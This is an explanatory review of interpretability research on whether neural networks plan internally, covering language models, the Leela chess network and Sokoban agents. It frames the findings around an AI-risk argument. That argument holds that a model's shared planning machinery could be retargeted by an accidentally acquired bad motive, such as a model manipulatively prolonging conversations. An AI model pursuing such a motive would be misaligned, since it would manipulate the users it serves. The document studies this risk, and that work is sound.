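# Shared planning machinery or task-specific heuristics: what the internals of language models show

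## What the question is and how researchers look inside a network

In neural network research, planning means representing a future output or state and using that representation to choose the steps that lead to it. A chess network plans if it represents a checkmate three moves away and picks its next move because of it. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, plans if it represents the last word of a line of verse early on and builds the line to fit. Researchers call this latent planning when it happens in the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) rather than in readable text. The alternative is a heuristic, a rule that maps features of the present input to an output without representing future steps. Both can produce behaviour that looks skilful, so researchers often can't tell from behaviour alone which one a network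 is using.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to settle it by taking trained networks apart and finding which internal parts produce which behaviour. What they find bears on an argument about AI risk. Call whatever in a model favours some outcomes over others a motive, whether developers trained it in deliberately or the model acquired it by accident. The argument has four premises:

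1. The model plans internally.
2. One planning mechanism serves many tasks.
3. That mechanism accepts whatever goal reaches it.
4. A bad motive can supply the goal.

If all four hold, a model would be able to use its full planning ability to pursue even a narrow bad motive. Suppose training on customer-service chats happened to leave a model with a slight tendency to keep people talking. The machinery that plans its software projects could also plan how to prolong conversations, so the model would not need to learn manipulation from scratch.

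The middle premises draw heavily on the writer John Wentworth. His essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes finding a model's internal search process and replacing its goal with a better one. A follow-up, *What’s General-Purpose Search*, discusses why trained systems might have a single search process that can work toward many goals. Wentworth meant the replacement as a safety measure, but the worry is that a bad motive could replace the goal in the same way.

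One premise can hold while another fails. *Searching for Goals*, an investigation of a small game-playing agent, found goals that the experimenter could at least partly replace, so something like premise 3 held. But those goals drove reflexes, and the agent had no long-range reasoning to redirect, so premise 1 failed.

### Planning and sharing are separate questions

Whether a network plans is a separate question from whether it uses the same mechanism for many tasks. An imaginary office assistant, for example, might prepare a speech, a trip or a budget by first representing the end point (the closing line, the arrival in Lisbon, the final total) and then working out what has to come before it. If one set of components does this for all three tasks, the planning is shared. If the assistant instead plans speeches and trips with unrelated sets of components, so that damage to its speech planner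 leaves its trip planning intact, it still plans, but each planner is task-specific.

The assistant also closes every bracket it opens. It uses a shared heuristic to do this, since the same rule fires in code, algebra and ordinary prose whenever a bracket is open and the phrase looks complete. Finally, it ends a letter with "Yours sincerely" whenever the greeting contains a surname. This heuristic is task-specific because the rule does nothing anywhere else.

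The argument works only for the assistant that uses a single planner for speeches, trips and budgets. If the planners are separate, a bad motive that reached the travel planner could ruin some trips, but that planner couldn't be used to plan speeches. The bracket rule illustrates a separate concern, that two tasks may use identical components even though neither involves planning.

### How a transformer produces text

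Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. The vector being updated at each token position is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it.

Each layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes how much weight to put on each earlier token and brings over a weighted mixture of the information at those positions. The MLP is a block of artificial neurons that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it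 to the text and runs the model again.

In this arrangement, a position can draw on earlier positions but not on later ones. A plan for the end of a line therefore has to be stored in the activations at some earlier token, where attention heads at later tokens can read it. The planning site is the position where changing the represented plan changes what the model later writes. In verse, researchers look for it first at the line break.

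### The tools

Individual neurons are hard to interpret. A typical one responds to many unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that each respond to one recognisable concept. One way to find them is to train a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates an MLP. The transcoder takes the vector x that enters the MLP, computes a list of feature activations z = f(Ex + b), nearly all of them zero, and predicts the MLP's output as Dz + c. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c until the prediction is close to the real output with few features active. To label a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely.

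The lists of features are long. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used 163,840 features for each MLP in Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used 30 million features in total for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic.

Once researchers have identified features, they can draw an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced which others in producing one output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace the MLPs with transcoders, add a correction for the transcoders' errors on the given prompt, and freeze the attention heads' weights at their values on that prompt. This makes the direct links between features linear. The strength of a link is the source feature's activation times a fixed weight, and a feature's total input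 is the sum of its incoming links. Pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The pruned graph is a candidate circuit, the set of components and links that produces the behaviour.

For example, Lindsey's team studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph contains a path from Dallas features to Texas features, and from Texas and "capital" features to features that promote "Austin". Such a graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the team tested it in that model by suppressing the Texas features and activating California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

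The method misses a lot. It holds attention fixed, so it traces what information moved between tokens but not why the attention heads moved it. The best replacement that Ameisen and colleagues built for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts when run without the prompt-specific correction. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are the successes.

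Three other tools need no transcoder. One is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from activations. The simplest probe multiplies the activation vector by a learned matrix and turns the result into a probability for each possible answer. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models complete a couplet whose opening line ended in a word like "fright". They also ran the models on an opening line with a different rhyme, and copied the activation at a single token and layer from that run into the "fright" run. If the second line of the couplet then rhymed with the other opening line, the copied activation helped to control the rhyme. Steering is a blunter method, in which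 the researcher adds a chosen direction to the activations during a run, or removes it, and observes what changes.

### Why a readable future word is not yet a plan

Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe on the activations at the token "4" could learn to predict, without error, that "10" will come three tokens later. The model needs only a rule that adds two to the latest number, so it does not have to represent 10 in advance. The probe can still predict 10 because it has learned how later numbers follow from the current one.

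This matters because for some years most of the evidence came from decoding. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) took single hidden states from GPT-J-6B, a six-billion-parameter model, and recovered the tokens beyond the next one with over 48% accuracy at the best layers. A baseline based only on which token tends to follow which reached 20%. For instance, they looked for "York" as well as "New" in the hidden state at the last word of "Madison Square Garden is located in". They did not call this planning, and "New York City" is such a common phrase that a representation of the place would probably be enough to make "York" recoverable.

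Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, asked why later tokens can be read from a model's internal state at earlier ones. One possibility is pre-caching, in which the model computes features that don't help with the current token but will help with later ones. The other is breadcrumbs, in which the features that best serve the current token also happen to be useful later. To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models, blocking the training signal through which errors at later tokens would normally change computation at earlier ones, so that training did not encourage pre-caching. On an artificial task that required advance computation, the myopic models did little better than always answering zero, while ordinary ones nearly solved it. On natural text, the myopic models did almost as well as ordinary ones. A small GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28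 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training (lower is better), against 5.33 for a version that could not use information from earlier positions. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

Newer evidence also favours breadcrumbs, at least as an explanation of what probes pick up. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found that the features in Google's Gemma 2 with the most influence on later tokens, relative to the next one, contributed less than others to decoding up to five tokens ahead. They read this as strong evidence against implicit planning. However, the tiny models they trained on children's stories did rely on pre-caching. Blocking it raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, though it left simple grammar mostly intact.

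Finding breadcrumbs doesn't rule out planning, though. Suppose a model must continue "Someone who handles financial records is". A representation of "accountant" helps it choose "an" over "a" as the next token, so the representation is a breadcrumb by Wu's definition, but it is also what a plan would look like. Nor does pre-caching always show planning, since a model could pre-cache a number and retrieve it ten tokens later without the number affecting the words in between.

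Other researchers have equated decoding with planning. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had generated any text. The probes predicted the length of the response, the animal that would appear in a story and the answer the model would give after its reasoning, all better than chance. They concluded that models plan part of their response as soon as they read the prompt. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) included decodability in their definition of planning. Using only the activations at the paragraph break in a three-billion-parameter model, they could reconstruct the next paragraph about as well as if they had seen its first five tokens. They left open how much the decoded information causes the model to produce that text.

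Hanna and Ameisen tested the animal result causally. They gave models 1,000 story openings and asked for a next sentence with a new animal in it. For Llama-3-8B, a Meta model that Dong and colleagues had also used, they confirmed that a probe could predict the coming animal fairly well. Then they replaced the activations at the last prompt token, at every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If those activations held the plan, the animal should have switched. It switched to the other prompt's animal in under 10% of cases, and most of the time it did not change at all. Llama-3-8B did respond more than the Qwen models, which is some evidence against dismissing the original claim outright. The patch also left the rest of the prompt in place, so the models could still use the original opening when generating later tokens. A plan held only at the end of the prompt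 therefore looks unlikely, but one spread across the prompt remains possible.

The rhyme experiments of Ma and Rui show most clearly the gap between what a probe can detect and what affects a model's output. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. Patching at that position redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, where up to 63% of completions switched. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models kept using the rhyme word at the end of the first line. Attention may simply carry information about that word to the line break without affecting later computation. Ma and Rui therefore distinguish "planning-compatible" representations, which a probe can find, from "causally active" planning sites.

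### A causal test in two parts

Hanna and Ameisen count a representation as planning only if it meets two conditions. Suppose the input is n tokens long and the model later produces a word t at position n + k, with k greater than 1. The first condition, forward planning, is that an earlier representation of t causes the model to produce t there. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write a lead-up that t fits into.

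The lead-up condition rules out many cases. A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and deleting that representation may stop "Austin" from appearing two tokens later. But the model would have written "is" in between whatever the capital was called, so this is only forward planning. The accountant sentence can meet both conditions, since "an" is right only because of the word that follows it. In Qwen-3 models, setting the features for the planned word to zero made a correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely when the model had got it wrong. Lindsey's team had earlier reported both effects over a longer stretch of text in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a representation of "rabbit" shaped the line of verse that ended in that word.

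Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, offer a test that is easier to automate. They look for a feature that promotes a future token, the target, then subtract that feature at an early position and let the model continue. They count the behaviour as planning only if the subtraction changes the next token, changes at least one word on the way to the target, and removes the target from the output. If the feature matters only just before the target appears, they call the behaviour improvisation. The test is weaker than Hanna and Ameisen's in one respect, because it requires the words on the way to change but does not check that they led towards the target. A large change to the activations can alter the wording even when there was no plan. Nainani's team partly guard against this by not classifying cases where steering produces gibberish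 or where the target was already in the prompt.

### Three grades of sharing

Passing such a test supports premise 1 for only one task. Testing premise 2 requires comparing tasks, and saying that they use "the same mechanism" can be a much stronger or weaker claim depending on what the phrase means.

Components are shared when several tasks use the same heads, layers or features. This is the strongest grade of sharing, and the risk argument depends on it, because changing a goal in one place could then redirect the model's behaviour in all of those tasks. Such reuse occurs outside planning. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that the circuits for two simple tasks, one about which person receives something and one about the colours of objects, share about 78% of their attention heads.

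The measured overlap between circuits depends heavily on how finely researchers divide the network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B and found 17 components common to all of them. Fourteen were entire MLP blocks, and two tasks count as sharing a block even if they use different features inside it. At the level of single neurons, the circuits were far more task-specific. The other three shared components were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the marker that opens the text. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that even a head that serves two tasks may respond to different facts in each, or affect later components differently.

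A shared template is a weaker form of sharing, in which different components follow the same pattern in different tasks. Hanna and Ameisen describe their planning circuits this way. Features for the planned word activate features that shape the words leading up to it, but the model does not use one circuit for every planning task. It seems to have learned similar circuits separately. A bad motive would then have to influence each circuit separately, and there would be no such circuit to influence in tasks where the model never learned to plan.

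A shared representation is a single encoding of a concept that many circuits can use. The "accountant" features in Qwen-3 seem to be an example, since they appear to represent the word in general, not specifically a word the model is about to say. A shared representation is not a common planner, but it could still let a motive influence several kinds of behavior. Anything that activated the encoding would affect every circuit that uses it, though each circuit would still perform only its own function.

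## Look-ahead in the chess network Leela

Chess is a convenient place to look for planning because a future step is easy to define and computers can check which move is best. The most closely studied case is Leela Chess Zero, an engine that pairs a neural network with a conventional search program. The network proposes moves, the program simulates them, and the network evaluates the resulting positions. After many rounds, the engine plays the move the program has explored most. The engine as a whole looks ahead because programmers built search into it.

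The open question concerns the network alone. Its policy network takes in a position and outputs a probability for every legal move, so researchers can switch off the search program and play the most probable move. The network runs once per turn, and no code makes it examine later positions. From here on, "Leela" means this network without the search. A bot that played this way reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, below the best humans but far above most amateurs.

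Heuristics could still explain play of that strength. For example, a player can find a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once, by imagining the position after the knight moves or by recognising an arrangement of pieces in which forks tend to work. Leela has about 109 million parameters, enough to store many such arrangements. It learned to imitate the results of searches by an earlier version of the engine, which it could have done by developing its own look-ahead or by accumulating rules that usually agree with the search.

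Leela is a transformer that processes the 64 squares of the board instead of tokens of text. Each square has its own residual stream, which passes through 15 layers with 24 attention heads each. Unlike the tokens in a language model, every square can attend to every other. Leela scores a move using only the final vectors for the square the piece leaves and the target square, where it lands.

### A knight sacrifice, move by move

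Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, guessed that Leela might also represent future moves on the squares those moves involve. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. To remove the ones that simple heuristics could solve, they discarded every puzzle in which a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% probability to any move the player needed to find. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50%, because if Leela failed a puzzle, they wouldn't know which of the many wrong continuations to look for inside the network. Finally, they kept only puzzles in which the opponent's reply was easy to predict, which left about 22,500.

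The filter makes look-ahead more likely but doesn't prove it. A network nearly 300 times larger could just have learned more heuristics, so the evidence has to come from Leela's internals.

In one of the puzzles, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. (A "move" in this research is one turn by one side, so the rook move is the third.) The knight move gives up a knight and is good only because it leads to checkmate. If Leela finds the knight move by looking ahead, the activations at h4 should affect the choice of g6, even though no piece is about to move to h4.

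The researchers tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they generated altered boards by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece, and looked for one that made Leela abandon the winning move but hardly changed the weak network's preferences. Such an alteration ruins the tactic without changing much that a shallow rule would use. They then copied Leela's activations from the altered board into its run on the original, one square at one layer at a time, and measured how much its preference for the winning move fell.

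In the knight puzzle, the square with the largest effect changed across layers. In an early layer it was h6, where the two boards differed. In the middle layers it was h4, where the rook would later move, and in late layers it was g6, where the knight was about to move. The effects followed the same sequence when averaged across all the puzzles.

Jenner's team measured the effects in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a move with probability p. At layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares that had no special role in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to about 37%.

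### How the information travels

If the activations at h4 influence a decision about g6, some part of the network must carry information between the two squares. When the researchers patched attention heads one at a time, head L12H12 had by far the largest average effect. A head's attention pattern consists of 4,096 (64 × 64) weights, one for each pair of squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, L12H12's largest weight was the one for information moving from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. In the knight puzzle, these squares are h4 and g6.

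The team then set this one weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a 50% probability to 18%. This is a large effect for one of about 1.5 million attention weights, and setting the other 4,095 weights in the same attention head to zero together had a much smaller one. In most puzzles the drop was smaller than 1.5, so Leela probably has other routes for the same information.

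Other heads seem to work out what a future move would achieve. Leela has 22 heads whose attention follows the knight's pattern of movement, 27 that follow the bishop's and 29 that follow the rook's. If the third move put a rook on a new square, for example, the researchers blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of that square, except back to the square the rook had come from, so that Leela could still represent the move but not its consequences. They used puzzles that continued beyond the third move, so that it had consequences to work out. In 60% of these puzzles, the blocking lowered the log odds of the winning first move by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other types of piece or blocking information from a random square had little effect.

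These comparisons matter because patching can mislead. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) examined a different chess transformer and found an activation direction corresponding to pins, in which a piece cannot move without exposing its king. Changing activations along that direction changed the network's evaluations, but control tests, including one with a placebo direction, made it less clear that pins explained the effect. Jenner's team made such comparisons for both the squares and the attention heads they tested, so general damage to the network is unlikely to explain their results.

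They also trained a probe to find the target square of the third move. It gives each square y a probability proportional to exp(h_y · M h₁), where h_y is the activation vector at y, h₁ is the vector at the first move's target square and M is a learned matrix. Attention heads calculate how strongly one square attends to another in much the same way, and the head L12H12 inspired this design. Using activations after layer 12, the probe was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe itself was not solving the puzzles.

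Together with the interventions, the probe's result fits the definition of planning well, since Leela represents a later move and chooses its present move because of it. Hanna and Ameisen's forward-planning condition doesn't apply as neatly. Leela chooses the rook move in a new run on the new board position, with no activations left over from the previous turn, so it has to work out the plan again each time.

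Jenner and colleagues also measured effects on Leela's estimate of its chance of winning, which comes from a separate output that uses the same layers. The results were similar, and L12H12 mattered there too. So the look-ahead informs two outputs, although both are used for playing chess.

The researchers do not have a full account of Leela's algorithm. They tested Leela on unusually complex positions and do not claim that it looks ahead in every position. They also note that chess may favour look-ahead more than other domains do. Because their tests followed a single line of play, they could not say whether Leela searches by comparing several lines.

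In 83% of the filtered puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. The effects were much weaker in the remaining puzzles, where zeroing L12H12's one special weight had less impact than zeroing all its other weights. Some of the machinery may therefore be specialised for sacrifices.

### How far ahead, and along how many lines

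Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's target square affected Leela's first move in most types of puzzle, though the size of the effect varied greatly. For the seventh move, the effect was small, and a probe on Leela did only slightly better than a probe on a random network. Leela seems to look ahead at most about seven moves (four by the player and three replies).

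How Leela handles these later moves bears on whether it has one look-ahead mechanism or many. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves landed on the same square. L12H12 responded most strongly when the player moved to a square, the opponent captured there, and the player's next move went somewhere else. The head responded to this sequence whether it began on the first, third or fifth move. In some puzzles it carried information directly from the fifth move's target square to the first's. The head therefore looks like a reusable component, since there is no obvious reason why separately memorised tactics would use the same head at different depths.

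The reuse has limits. L12H12 matters most when the line ends in checkmate, while a neighbouring head, L12H17, matters more in longer lines that don't. When the first three moves all land on different squares, no single head stands out. A few types of puzzle also don't fit the pattern Cruz proposed. Even within chess, Leela seems to combine some shared parts with others specialised for particular situations.

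To look for alternative lines, Cruz needed positions in which Leela gave similar probabilities to two first moves, with a fairly predictable continuation after each. Only about 600 of Lichess's four million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. L12H12 also seemed to carry information within each line without mixing the two.

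This is good evidence that Leela represents and uses more than one line. It is less clear whether it compares them. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to one, so anything that lowers one candidate's probability raises those of its rivals. Leela might evaluate each line independently and leave the choice to the final step, which turns scores into probabilities. That would be search only in a weak sense, because no internal process would weigh one line against another or decide which to examine next.

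Work on a newer Leela network gives similar evidence. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's attention and MLP layers into sparse features and identified the 100 that most influenced each of the top two moves. Of all the features in the two sets, an average of only 7% were in both, and this fell below 2% when the network strongly preferred one move. Suppressing a feature also affected later features for the same move much more than those for the other move. These results suggest that the network assesses candidate moves largely in parallel, though the pathways found were for candidate moves, not whole lines of play.

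A sceptic could accept these findings and still argue that Leela doesn't plan, because it may only have learned a huge stock of patterns that span several moves, such as "sacrifice here, pawn takes, rook mates there". A pattern like that would include the rook's future square, so patching the square would disrupt it. Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Leela reuses L12H12 at different depths, which counts against pure memorisation, but patterns can be general too. Even a network that worked this way would meet the definition of planning used here. The objection matters more to whether Leela's planning is general, since a stock of chess patterns would be of little use for any other goal.

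### Solutions that disappear

A network that contains look-ahead may not act on it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same Leela network with a version of the logit lens, a method that feeds the activations from an intermediate layer into the output stage, skipping the layers in between. This shows which move the network would choose if its processing stopped at that layer. The choices generally improve with depth. In a tournament between the layers, ratings rose from about 600 after the first layer to 1,670 after the second-to-last and 2,268 for the full network.

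In many puzzles, though, the correct move ranked first in an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using filters like those of Jenner's team, they collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. They also required Leela to play the rest of the winning line correctly after being given the first move. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate. In one, a mate in two, Leela's final output gave the correct first move a probability of 5.8%.

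The researchers repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles and again found evidence of look-ahead, which suggests that the intermediate layers had not found the correct move by luck. Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and later layers. Cutting the single link in L12H12 lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles. In the mate in two, the same cut lowered that move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

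Sandmann's team conclude that look-ahead works normally in forgotten puzzles. The effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, partly because a move with a low probability has less room to fall. A more direct test used puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first in the second-to-last layer. Cutting the L12H12 link removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them. In those cases, look-ahead was clearly helping to keep the correct move first. In the others, Leela may have used different routes for the same information, or heuristics may also have supported the move.

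Most of the override happens at the very end. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still on top after the last attention step, which leaves only the final MLP to displace it. The moves that lost out had a lot in common. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% of them Leela replaced the solution with a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. The researchers suspected a learned preference for safe play, which usually helps in ordinary games but fails when the best move is a sacrifice. ("Safe" here refers to chess, to things like protecting one's own king.)

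They measured this preference with formulas from the chess program Stockfish, which score properties such as king safety and threats. Early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats, and later layers shifted towards moves that reduced the opponent's threats and protected Leela's own king. The team then steered the second-to-last layer to put less weight on the opponent's threats. With this steering, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more than before and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Steering in random directions had far less effect.

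This is strong evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the override, but the preference may not be the whole cause. With the same steering, Leela also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the steering must do more than stop Leela from overriding solutions it had already found. Weakening the preference probably helps with puzzles in general, because so many of them reward sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't describe how the network implements the preference.

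Lin's team found a similar failure in the newer network. White could give checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. When the researchers suppressed a feature that detected White's own pawn on g2, the probability of the checkmate rose to 90.6%. They traced the low initial probability to too much weight on defence. A mate in one hardly requires look-ahead, so the case provides little evidence about planning, but it shows that a defensive consideration made a second network less likely to choose a winning move.

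Training on the forgotten puzzles would have pushed Leela towards their solutions. When Sandmann's team ran the search that supplies the network's training targets on each puzzle, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. Leela more likely learned to prefer safer moves from ordinary games, where caution helps, and carried that preference over to rare positions where it doesn't. Despite these failures, the final layer raises the tournament rating by about 600 points and makes the engine's search more efficient on puzzles that Leela solves.

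Leela therefore contains both look-ahead and heuristics, and its final move depends on how the two combine. This makes both its successes and its failures harder to interpret. A researcher who assumed that the look-ahead circuit controlled the output would mispredict Leela's move in thousands of puzzles, while one who saw only the wrong moves might conclude that Leela couldn't solve them. Sandmann and colleagues point to similar reports from language models, where a correct answer can be read from the middle layers but the last layers replace it with a wrong one.

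### What follows for the four premises

Leela supports the first premise, that the model plans internally, by showing that a network can learn a form of look-ahead that nobody built into it. Leela developed this ability while learning to imitate the results of search. That makes it more plausible that other networks could learn to plan, but it doesn't show that language models do, since they learn from text, where a lack of foresight is rarely penalized as reliably as it is in chess.

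Leela provides only a hint about the second premise, that one mechanism serves many tasks. L12H12 does similar work at several depths, but different heads do that work in different kinds of position. Leela also only plays chess, so it can't show whether separate tasks would share a planner.

The third premise is that the planning mechanism can work towards whatever goal it is given. Leela learned to win, and none of these experiments gave its look-ahead a different goal, such as losing as quickly as possible. The steering experiment changed how much caution counted in the choice of move, but it did not show the look-ahead working towards a new goal.

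The preference for safe play is still relevant to the fourth premise, that a bad motive can supply the goal, because it is a motive in the broad sense, acquired as a by-product of training. In forgotten puzzles, however, the preference does not seem to guide Leela's look-ahead. The look-ahead still supports the winning line, and the preference then outweighs that support. So a motive can change what Leela does without guiding the look-ahead.

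## Plans in networks that play Sokoban

Some networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban carry their plans over from one move to the next, and researchers have traced much of the planning in one of them to individual weights. Leela, by contrast, computes its look-ahead anew on every turn, and nobody has fully explained how.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto marked target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull, so a box in a corner stays there. Because there are only as many boxes as targets, pushing a box into a corner without a target loses the level. The effects of other mistakes appear later. Suppose a target lies at the mouth of a corridor with a box right beside it, and a second box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target fills that target but blocks the corridor. To avoid this, the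 player has to consider a push that is still many moves away.

This line of work began at DeepMind, where Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network with model-free reinforcement learning (*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, 2019). The network tried moves, and training adjusted its weights to make well-rewarded moves more likely. It had no simulator of the game and no planning module. It received 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box on a target, and lost a small amount for every step.

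The network is a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, and kernels (small grids of weights) update a square's numbers from those of the squares around it. The most studied version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, with each run called a tick. The network is recurrent, so it keeps its stored numbers from one move to the next.

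After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of new levels. A large network without memory solved 96%, and an architecture designed for planning solved 84%. The DRC had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its performance dropped by just 3.5% on levels with seven. It also solved about 5% more of a harder set of levels when Guez and colleagues gave it extra time by making the player stand still for a few steps at the start.

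They took these results as signs of planning, but acknowledged that they had judged the network only by its behaviour, so heuristics remained a possible explanation.

### Reading the plan square by square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside a DRC they had trained. They guessed that the network would store each part of its plan at the square it concerned, much as Jenner's team had guessed for Leela. One probe predicted whether the player would step onto a given square later in the level, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the player would push a box off that square, and in which direction. The possible outputs of each probe were up, down, left, right and never.

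The box probe's F1 score was above 0.91 for all four directions in the second layer (a score of 1 means no false alarms and no misses). A probe that saw only the visible contents of the square and its eight neighbours scored about 0.4. When the researchers drew the box probe's predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

The same team also tested whether the network stored a numbered list of moves, with entries such as "left in three steps' time". Probes for such a list did only slightly better than probes on the visible board, so the plan seems to be more like a map of routes than a list of instructions.

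In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained another copy of the DRC and used a similar box probe on some of the hardest levels. The probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, which is far ahead given that half of the training levels take 30 steps or fewer to solve.

Bush and colleagues decoded the plan at every tick, so they could watch it form. Some routes grew forwards from a box, others grew backwards from a target, and several could grow at once. The network also changed routes that had problems. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a short corridor, where the box would have cut the player off from another box. A few ticks later, it had switched to a longer route. In other levels, it initially planned to send two boxes to the same target, then rerouted one of them to a free target.

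These are hand-picked examples on levels built to make the plan easy to see, so they show what the network can do but not how often it does it. In a broader test on 1,000 ordinary levels, the decoded plan became more accurate with each extra tick before the first move. The corridor problem suggests more specifically that the network uses the extra time to extend routes. Without extra time, the network solved at least half of the levels with a two-square corridor. With a 14-square corridor, it needed three extra steps to do as well, which makes sense if a route has to grow back along the whole corridor before it can affect the first push.

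### Pacing to gain time

In an ordinary game, the network is penalized for every step, even one that only gives it more time to compute. Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the player sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box. They suspected that training had encouraged this because it gave the network more ticks before a push it couldn't undo.

Several results support this explanation. Most of the circling began in the first five steps of a level, when the plan was least complete. On hard levels, the plan's F1 score was 51% at the start of a cycle, against 68% at the same point in levels where the player was not circling. It then improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them. Making the player stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. The researchers also replaced each cycle with the same number of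 steps standing still. In at least 60% of levels, the player then followed its original path for at least 30 steps.

They also retrained the network with an option to stay put, which carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often the network used this option, while the total number of steps spent circling or waiting remained about the same. Some cycles are probably still accidental. A probe for whether the player was in a cycle did poorly, so the network may have learned to circle without representing that it is circling.

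The extra time helps mainly by preventing early mistakes. Six steps of standing still raised the solve rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points: the network newly solved 6.9% of the levels and newly failed 2.2%. In the newly solved levels, the network without extra time had put its first box on a target about four steps too early.

### Making the network follow another plan

Bush and colleagues edited the decoded plan to test whether it causes the moves, which the evidence so far doesn't show. Each possible probe output has its own direction in the activations, so adding the "never" direction at a square should remove that square from the plan, and adding the "down" direction should put a downward move there.

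The researchers built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. Without edits, the network took the short path. The researchers then added the vector for "never" along the short path and the vector for a single arrow at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the network then solved 90% to 99% of the levels by the long path. Adding random vectors of similar size worked in only about 30% of cases. In 200 other levels, they tried to make the network send a box to its target by a longer route, and this worked 56% to 81% of the time. The decoded plan also changed, so the edits did more than push the player off course.

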